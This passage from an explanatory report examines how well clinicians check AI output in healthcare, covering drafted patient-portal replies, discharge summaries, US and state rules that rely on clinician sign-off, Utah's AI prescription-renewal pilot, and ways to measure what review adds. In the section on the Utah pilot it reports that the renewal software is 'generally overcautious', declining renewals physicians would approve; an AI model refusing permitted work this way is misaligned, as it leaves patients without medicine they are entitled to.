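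A draft can also commit the doctor to work. In one San Diego example, a patient who had lost weight on a drug mentioned that the pharmacy stocked a 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to prescribe that dose, though it recommended an appointment first, and promised to update the patient's chart and check whether any tests were due. The doctor kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a question about side effects, since the dose was fairly high. The doctor also checked the records before replying and told the patient that no tests were needed.

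### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro, who also led the scripted-visit audit of ambient scribes, and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in drafts like these. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors.

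Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave out-of-date advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

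At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, though one physician caught all four.

Of the 20 physicians, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft without correcting the error.

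Nineteen of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, 16 that they reduced mental effort and 15 that they were safe to use. All but one had just sent at least one draft containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have lapsed because most of the drafts were sound, but eighteen messages seems a short run for that. The child's case better fits another of their explanations, functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer keeps a doctor from considering others. A stomach virus is a reasonable explanation for a vomiting child, and a physician who reads it first has to set it aside before thinking of diabetes.

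The simulation had no group of physicians who replied without drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the same problems unaided. Errors were also more common than they are likely to be in practice, as in other planted-error trials. Outside the simulation, a family doctor may know the child and can telephone the parents. Some clinics also limit the risk in advance. Stanford's system did not draft replies to messages sent on another person's behalf, which would presumably have excluded messages from parents about their children.

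### Drafts that nobody uses

Physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but clinicians in real clinics leave most drafts unused. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available when they replied. The rate ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among primary care pharmacists. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a rate of 19.4% among 75 health professionals at a New York health system. The rate had risen from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its instructions to the model.

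The New York software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% is a share of answered messages, as at Stanford, clinicians used about 4% of all drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was similarly low across live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

AI drafts have saved little time. Researchers in San Diego gave them to 25 physicians immediately and to another 27 three weeks later, in random order. They compared both groups with 70 colleagues who never had the drafts. Reading time per message rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), writing time did not change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer. In the group that started first, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Five extra seconds is not long enough to read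 a typical draft, since the two that Tai-Seale and colleagues print in full are 103 and 160 words long. Some doctors may have read the draft after clicking to use it, which the researchers counted as writing time, and others evidently did not read it at all.

According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, AI drafts in New York cut the time taken to answer a message by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds, but reviewing and editing them could cancel out the gain.

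The Stanford pilot found no significant change in time, but clinicians' average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion scores fell too. The drafts are unlikely to explain all of this, because the average clinician used fewer than nine of them in five weeks. Some clinicians may have felt relieved simply because the hospital was trying to help with their inboxes. The pilot also had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys.

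### How far a draft is from the doctor's own reply

One reason for the low use may be that the drafts differ from what clinicians would write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) drew on 146,000 patient messages at a large rural health system, each with the reply a clinician had written between 2020 and 2024. The health system did not allow the AI models to answer live messages, and the researchers tested them offline on several hundred cases. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) incorrectly presents the work as a study of a portal that already uses AI drafts.

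Researchers split a clinician's reply into sentences and had a program look for each one in the AI draft. Recall is the share of the reply found in the draft, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The researchers combine them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and treat the result as the share of editing the draft would save. For example, if two sentences of a four-sentence reply appear in a ten-sentence draft, recall is 50% and precision is 20%, so the score is 0.29.

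The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, with 43% recall and 20% precision. By this measure, a clinician would delete about four-fifths of the draft and still have to write more than half of the reply. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that drafts won't help much until doctors need to change less than 30% of the text.

Most of this mismatch probably isn't error. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24, so the best AI drafts matched a doctor's reply about as well as a colleague's reply did. That comparison involved only 40 messages, but it suggests that a clinician who rewrites most of a draft may be expressing a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

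The table compares clinicians' replies with those of three small AI models that had no special instructions. The models differed from clinicians in one way that matters for safety.

| Share of replies that | Clinicians | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Ask about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Give a medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Set out tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |

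Some of the clinicians had a list of recommended themes when they wrote their replies, which may have prompted extra questions. Even so, the models tended to answer when a clinician would have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Leaving out such a question is an error of omission, like the missed diabetes in Biro's simulation.

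Clinicians also spend editing time on less important matters, such as scheduling. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but changes to scheduling took the most time overall because they were so frequent.

### Why low use and poor checking can go together

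A clinician can reject a draft at a glance because it is too long or too gushing, or because the patient only needs a one-word answer. Checking whether a draft is correct takes longer, since the clinician has to compare it with the patient's message and the record. Clinicians can therefore reject many drafts and still not check the rest carefully. They are likely to keep the fluent drafts, which may also be the hardest to doubt.

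Using fewer drafts still protects patients by limiting how many errors can reach them. Suppose software writes 1,000 drafts, 20 of which contain a serious error, and clinicians use 200. If the errors don't affect which drafts they choose, about four of the 200 contain one. If clinicians catch one-third of the errors, as in the simulation, about three reach patients. If they used all 1,000 drafts, about 13 would. To reduce that to three by checking alone, they would have to catch about 87% of the errors.

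This protection shrinks as clinicians use more of the drafts. If the hospital made the drafts shorter and warmer and clinicians began using 600 of them, about eight errors would get through, unless the drafts also became more accurate. A hospital that treats rising use as a sign of success should check that the error rate is falling at least as fast.

The example could be too pessimistic if clinicians tend to discard the faulty drafts. The live studies can't settle this because they mainly measured use, time and the length of replies. A hospital could find out by checking for errors in samples of both the drafts its clinicians used and those they ignored.

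### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

A child's emergency discharge papers give the family and other doctors a record of what staff found and what should happen next. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a randomised trial that researchers posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026. They assigned 153 children either to papers that staff assembled from standard templates or to papers that a language model drafted on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

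Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) before signing. The researchers also tracked two kinds of error from the draft to the final version.

| Error in the draft | Number | Clinicians removed or corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 55% |

With only 22 errors of each kind, the catch rates are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

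If the draft adds a symptom or treatment that was never part of the visit, it stands out to the doctor, who has just examined the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the doctor already has the right meaning in mind. Suppose a doctor types "BS normal" for a child with a stomach ache, meaning bowel sounds, and the draft says "breath sounds normal". The doctor probably listened to the child's chest as well, so the sentence is believable and may even be true. To notice the error, the doctor has to remember typing the abbreviation and check how the draft expanded it.

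Clinicians often shorten AI text, which may also have widened the gap. A doctor who deletes a paragraph because it is too long removes any unsupported statement in it, even without noticing the error. Trimming is less likely to fix a wrong expansion, which is usually in a sentence the doctor wants to keep. The 82% may therefore overstate how many unsupported statements the doctors recognised as false.

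Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, but 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If 5% of AI-drafted records contained a seriously consequential error, a sample of 58 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. The trial also took place in one department and did not follow the children's health afterwards.

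A technical fix could reduce wrong expansions. The software could leave an abbreviation as the doctor typed it, or expand it only from a list the department has approved, and highlight each expansion for the doctor to check against the original. Any of these would probably work better than telling doctors to read more carefully, since most of them had read closely enough to make changes.

The drafts did not improve families' understanding either. At follow-up, it matched the record about equally well in both groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

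### Hospital discharge summaries in London

The summary of an adult's hospital stay takes longer to write because the facts are spread over days of notes. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which Goldsmith and colleagues compared AI summaries with doctors' own. For half of 1,294 real hospital stays, GPT-4o mini wrote a summary from the electronic record. For the rest, the researchers kept the summary a clinician had written at the time. Twelve doctors judged the summaries without knowing which ones AI had written.

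Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, gives the scores for potential harm from missing or incorrect information.

| | AI summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer would sign with minor changes or none | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more for the account of the stay | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more for the plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

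The AI summaries did better on every measure, but the reviewers' standard for signing was not strict. Of the AI summaries, 8% needed more than minor changes, while 26.8% scored 3 or more for harm in the plan. Reviewers were therefore willing to sign at least 18% of the summaries with minor changes at most, despite their high harm scores. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a small edit can sometimes remove a serious danger, such as a wrong dose. Still, approval rates alone are a poor measure of safety.

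A clinician had presumably signed each of the human-written summaries when the patient went home, yet reviewers wanted more than minor changes to 30% of them. The reviewers had no patients waiting, so they could be more demanding. But the result suggests that the signature on an ordinary discharge summary is weak evidence of quality, whether or not AI drafted it.

The study covered short stays, with a median of three days, and a model may do worse with weeks of intensive care notes. The reviewers also judged the AI drafts before anyone had edited them, so the study does not show whether a doctor's review improves them.

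In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays written by either a physician or a language model, aiming to bring both up to the same standard. The AI summaries needed over 20% fewer edits, and attending physicians rated the edited versions of both kinds equal in overall quality. But the edited AI summaries contained more hallucinations, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most were minor, often awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The residents may have left more errors in the AI text because it needed less work, giving them fewer reasons to stop and check. Editing can also remove good material. In a Korean study of emergency discharge notes, reported by the urgent care journal JUCM, edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the raw drafts.

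Doctors seem more willing to use AI for discharge summaries than for messages. TechTarget reports a ten-week pilot in which a tool called MedAgentBrief emailed physicians a new summary of each patient's stay every night. Physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges, nearly three times the rate for message drafts at Stanford. A doctor can answer many messages in a sentence, but summarising a hospital stay from scratch is slow, so even an imperfect draft saves work. Higher use means that more patients depend on physicians checking the drafts.

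The NHS has begun to use a separate tool in live care. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that it drafts discharge letters from medical records at Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust. During the pilot, senior doctors warned that AI summaries could lose clinically relevant information (*AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn*, 2026). The GP who receives the letter would struggle to notice an omission without having seen the hospital's notes. The hospital doctor can check the letter against the notes, but that means rereading them, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

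## Rules that make clinician review a condition

Lawmakers and regulators rely on clinician review, which hospital doctors struggle to find time for. In the United States, software can avoid medical-device regulation if clinicians are able to review its advice. In California, a clinic does not have to tell a patient that AI wrote a message if a clinician has reviewed it. The rules require different proof of review, and most require very little.

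### The US exemption for software a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted certain decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption, which applies only if software meets all four of these criteria:

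- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

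To meet the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the data the software uses and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing data. Some developers may need to run usability tests. Developers don't have to show that clinicians in ordinary practice read this information, or that it helps them catch mistakes. It may not always help, since citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice in the planted-error trials.

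FDA regulates software meant for urgent decisions as a medical device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice and because automation bias increases when people have to act fast. This includes sepsis alerts and software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration. Warnings about drug interactions can be exempt, even though clinicians override about four-fifths of them, because the criterion requires only that a clinician be able to review the advice.

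### The January 2026 revision

FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of such size and quote the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The 2022 version treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic for the doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The developer has to judge when only one option is appropriate, and may be wrong about a particular patient.

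A list of options is not much of a safeguard, even though it makes a doctor choose rather than just agree with a single answer. In the trial with radiologists, they accepted wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

FDA also moved its point about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington (2026), a law firm, says that this leaves the overall approach unchanged, and that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The definition matters because FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test, but does plan to enforce them if the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It is unclear how FDA would treat a tool that predicts the risk over the next week.

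### Messages in California and records in Texas

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the message must say so and explain how to contact a human. Under the text passed by the California Legislature (2024), the clinic can leave out both statements if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

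An earlier draft, summarised in an analysis for the California Assembly, required the notice even on messages a clinician had reviewed, and allowed it to mention the review. Patients would have learned that software wrote the message and that a clinician checked it. The final law exempts reviewed messages from the notice, so patients may learn neither. The exemption has a reasonable rationale, since patients would soon ignore a notice on every message, and a doctor who sends the text as their own is responsible for it regardless of who or what wrote it.

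But the exemption doesn't require a record of the review. Physicians who break the law answer to their licensing board (Medical Board of California, 2024), but a board would struggle to prove that a doctor had opened a draft without reading it. Even a doctor who reads the draft can miss a serious error. The physicians in Biro's simulation had presumably read their drafts, so the exemption would have covered their replies, including the stomach-virus advice for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. A notice might have given the parents a reason to question that advice.

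The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all records created with AI, in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell their patients about this use of AI, even if they have reviewed its work. Diagnostic purposes include recommendations about treatment, but an AI scribe that only writes up the visit may fall outside the law.

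The bill was stricter when first introduced in the Texas Legislature. It would have required practitioners to review the AI's information "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. A House amendment replaced that wording with the reference to the board's standards. The amended duty is easier to meet, because a doctor can follow record-keeping standards and still miss an error. Under the original wording, any missed error might have been a breach.

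The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each deliberate one. The law firm Hendershot Cowart prudently tells practitioners to document their review, though the section on AI does not mention documentation. If practitioners document their review with a stock sentence, as teaching physicians did under Medicare's attestation rules, the record will show only that they inserted the sentence.

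### Scribes in England and Australia

In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to review the output before anyone acts on it. It says that software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. If it is, the maker has to register it with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, in the lowest risk class or higher. Makers of most devices in the lowest class declare their own compliance, so registration does not mean that anyone independent has measured the scribe's error rate.

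Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only turns a conversation into a note, but does if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not mention. The same product could therefore be a medical device in England but not in Australia, though doctors in both countries have to check its notes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also warns clinicians about automation bias, but experiments have had mixed results on whether a general warning helps.

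### What a signature makes the clinician answerable for

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Signing a faulty note is not malpractice in itself, because a patient who sues generally has to show that the clinician fell short of the standard expected of a competent professional and that this caused harm. Suppose a doctor signs an AI draft that omits a penicillin allergy, and a colleague who relies on the note prescribes penicillin. If the patient has a severe reaction, the doctor who signed will have to explain why they didn't notice the omission. Blaming the software is a poor defence, because the signature was meant to ensure that a doctor checked its work.

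Critics argue that these rules move risk from the companies and hospitals that choose the software to the person who signs. Under the FDA exemption, for example, a developer can avoid device regulation because a professional can check the advice, a hospital buys the software to save the professional time, and the professional is held responsible for the errors that get through. The shift is only partial, because hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of the clinicians they employ. A doctor in independent practice has less protection, especially if the contract excludes the vendor's liability.

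Defenders of sign-off reply that patients are safer when one identifiable person is accountable. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A patient who is harmed knows whom to ask, and that person could lose their licence, which gives them a reason to refuse bad software. If a vendor, a hospital and several clinicians shared responsibility, each could blame the others.

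That is a good reason to hold the clinician answerable, but not the clinician alone. Accountability protects patients by changing what people do, and a busy doctor can do little about a fault that recurs in thousands of drafts. In the children's emergency department, clinicians corrected only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. The developer could fix that fault for all patients at once, and would have more reason to do so if it shared the cost of the harm.

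### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing software that would eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains, but Utah can waive some of its own rules for companies that test AI under state supervision. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, although its own guidance classes software that makes recommendations to patients as a medical device.

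The company, Doctronic, runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The terms of its pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from AI.

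| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In Phase 2, a physician might find a mistake only after the patient has started taking the pills. The initial run of 250 patients is also short. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, so that is little more than one patient per drug, and physicians may see no renewals for some drugs before the software starts acting alone. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much better test, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could plausibly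 be as high as 1.2%.

The agreement also reduces the responsibility that comes with being named on a prescription. A licensed provider may appear as the "named prescriber", and Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline providers who only lend their name and have no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but its terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

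In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that Doctronic drop the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, lists updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts have not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. This supports the case for sign-off, because patients would have had a much weaker claim under the company's terms than against an ordinary prescriber.

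### Objections and early results

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and that every refill needs a clinical reassessment. It urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in Phase 1. That review addresses the objection about reassessment only until Phase 1 ends. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

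Doctronic also works from a list of dispensed medicines and the patient's own answers, usually without the full medical record, so it may miss a recent kidney test or a hospital's decision last month to stop the drug. The state's memorandum accepts that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But it points out that busy practices often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients who run out of medicine can also be harmed. The memorandum therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or offer them a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

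Part of its reasoning was that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. That is doubtful, because the same memorandum names metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as one for which kidney tests are relevant. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring up-to-date laboratory results for the anticoagulant apixaban.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all in Phase 1. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At these rates, the software would recommend renewing 180 of every 250 prescriptions, and physicians would disagree with about 16 of those recommendations. Without prior review, those 16 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

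Many of the disagreements may be harmless. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, and the system is generally overcautious. But even if the agreement rates are equal, the software's mistakes could be more dangerous than doctors' differences of opinion. And although overcaution explains the renewals that the software refused, it doesn't explain those it approved against a physician's judgment.

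Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate if the physicians saw the software's recommendation before deciding. The state set a stricter test for a second company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the state set no minimum rate, and its 91% would fall well short of Legion's standard if the two measures are comparable.

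These results do not show how patients fare when nobody reviews a renewal before it is issued, because a physician had to authorise every renewal in Phase 1. Utah is expanding its programme anyway. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. California is moving the other way: in September, Governor Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing licensed clinical work. Paubox reported before the signing that the bill, if signed, would take effect on 1 January 2027.

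## How to measure what clinician review adds

Physicians in Utah agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended, but that figure doesn't show how much their review added. Their disagreement on the other 9% may have protected some patients from unsuitable prescriptions, or it may have held up medicine that patients needed. To find out, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the software had acted alone.

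### A formula for the value of review

The counterfactual value of review has three parts:

Value of review = harm prevented by catching errors − harm done by spoiling correct output − cost of the reviewer's time

The harm that review prevents is the number of errors in the output, multiplied by the share the reviewer catches (the catch rate) and by the average harm an uncaught error would do. The harm that review causes is the number of correct outputs, multiplied by the share the reviewer makes wrong (the spoil rate) and by the average harm from those mistakes. The value of the time lost is the number of minutes spent on review, multiplied by the value per minute of what the clinician would otherwise have done. Hospitals rarely consider the harm that review causes, although *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts risks that human intervention introduces as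 well as those from the AI.

| Quantity | What it takes to measure it | How often anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Checking output against a recording, a record or a known answer | Often, but by standards that disagree |
| Catch rate | Knowing which errors were there before the review | Rarely outside simulations |
| Spoil rate | Checking the clinician's changes as well as the software's text | Very rarely |
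| Harm per error | Following patients afterwards | Almost never |
| Time | Reading computer logs | Often |
| Value of the time | Knowing what the clinician would have done instead | Almost never |

The harm a doctor prevents by catching an error depends on who else would have caught it. Catching a wrong dose prevents little harm if a pharmacist would have stopped it anyway, but it could save a life if the doctor is the last person to check.

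### A worked example

Suppose software drafts 1,000 notes and 50 of them (5%) contain one serious error each, close to the rate physicians reported in the Davis pilot. Suppose also that a doctor spends one minute reviewing each note, and that a serious error does the same harm whether the software or the doctor made it.

A doctor who catches one-third of the errors, about the rate in the simulation with patient messages, removes 17 and leaves 33. Catching four-fifths, about the rate for unsupported statements in the children's discharge papers, removes 40 and leaves 10. The table shows the effect if the doctor also adds a serious error to some of the 950 sound notes, for example by deleting a true allergy.

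| Sound notes spoiled | Net errors removed, one-third caught | Minutes of review per net error removed | Net errors removed, four-fifths caught | Minutes of review per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| 1% (9.5 notes) | 7 | 140 | 30.5 | 33 |
| 2% (19 notes) | −2 | No net benefit | 21 | 48 |

A doctor who catches one-third of the flawed notes is worse than no reviewer if they spoil more than about 1.8% of the sound ones. For a doctor who catches four-fifths, the threshold is about 4.2%.

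Better software makes review harder to justify. If only 1% of 1,000 notes contained a serious error, the weaker reviewer would catch about three of the ten errors, and would do net harm by spoiling more than about 0.3% of the sound notes. A doctor whose review was useful could therefore start doing net harm as the software improves, even while reading just as carefully.

The 5% error rate is also uncertain because audits of scribes apply different standards. At the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found, even the weaker reviewer who spoils 2% of sound notes would remove about 90 more errors than they introduced. But a looser standard counts many harmless errors, so the average harm per error would be lower.

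### Comparing the draft with the signed version

In the simplest design, independent reviewers score the raw draft and the clinician's signed version without knowing which is which. The difference in scores reflects both the errors the clinician caught and any they introduced. Song, Park and colleagues used this design at a hospital in Seoul in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025). Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases by hand, took an hour's break and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other emergency physicians rated each version from 1 to 5.

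| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts shorter but slightly less complete and correct. The physicians probably cut some useful details along with the padding. The raters saw each AI draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, so they may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case, the drops in completeness and correctness were no longer significant, but that analysis used a sixth of the ratings, so it could have missed a real difference.

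Average scores poorly reflect the value of catching a rare error. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in. An invented procedure could matter more to the patient than a slightly thinner history in every other note, but it barely changes the averages.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested how physicians' edits changed an AI system's diagnoses. Google's AMIE system questioned actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then wrote a note and a draft message with a diagnosis and plan. Experienced primary care doctors edited these as if they were responsible for the patient, and independent physicians rated the versions from before and after the edits. The reported percentages imply that the edits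 improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. When the same group of doctors reviewed the work of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, their edits improved the diagnoses in 10 of the 60.

Most of the researchers work for Google, and the doctors often shortened AMIE's notes by deleting its reasoning, which could lower a rating without changing the patient's care. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer has less to add when the draft is good. The doctors spent about 40% less time than when they did a whole text consultation themselves, but that is the time saved by using the AI. The formula should use the time they spent on review, because without review they would have spent none.

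This design needs a reliable record of the truth. The Seoul and Google studies had one because their cases were fixed in advance. In a clinic, a doctor may add something true that the microphone never picked up, and a rater who has only the recording would count it as an error.

### Planting errors in live work

A hospital could plant errors in real drafts to measure what share clinicians catch under ordinary working conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software engineering, recommends tracking how many planted faults reviewers find over time. It also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is measurably wrong, since someone who never overrides an imperfect AI isn't reviewing its work.

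To measure how often doctors catch errors, the software could deliberately change a dose in one draft out of every 100. When the doctor signed, the software would hold the note back, show the doctor the change and restore the right dose. The hospital would have to be certain that no planted error could reach a patient, and it should tell doctors that some drafts contain planted errors. Doctors might then read more carefully, which would be a benefit for as long as the programme continued.

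The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. A doctor who catches 18 of 30 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. At one planted error per 100 drafts, the doctor would have to review 3,000 drafts to get even that rough an estimate. A hospital would do better to pool results across a department and use them to compare types of error. It would also need to check doctors' changes to sound drafts, because planted errors don't measure how often doctors make them worse.

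### Sending some output through without review

The most direct test is to choose at random which outputs a clinician reviews and let the rest take effect unreviewed. Any difference in patients' outcomes is the effect of the review, including harm from mistakes that clinicians introduce. Most rules that require sign-off forbid this, and few doctors would accept it for anything dangerous. Utah's third phase could come close, because physicians are to review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. It would be an experiment if the state picked those renewals at random and physicians reviewed them before pharmacies filled them.

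Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that unreviewed notes harm one patient in 1,000 and that review halves this. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 47,000 notes in each group. With a smaller trial, researchers could count errors in the final notes, which are much more common than injuries, but they would then have to assume how much harm each error does.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes leaving every decision to a person and randomising, case by case, whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. This design is legal almost anywhere and shows whether the advice improves decisions. The comparison with AI acting alone is harder because of the selective labels problem: the decision determines which outcome can be observed. If a doctor admits a patient whom the software would have sent home, nobody learns how that patient would have fared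 at home. The paper's method can therefore only give upper and lower limits for how the software would have done on its own.

A hospital that sends only its riskier outputs to a clinician could compare cases just above and just below the cut-off, as Stanford did with its deterioration alert.

### Clinician alone, AI alone and both

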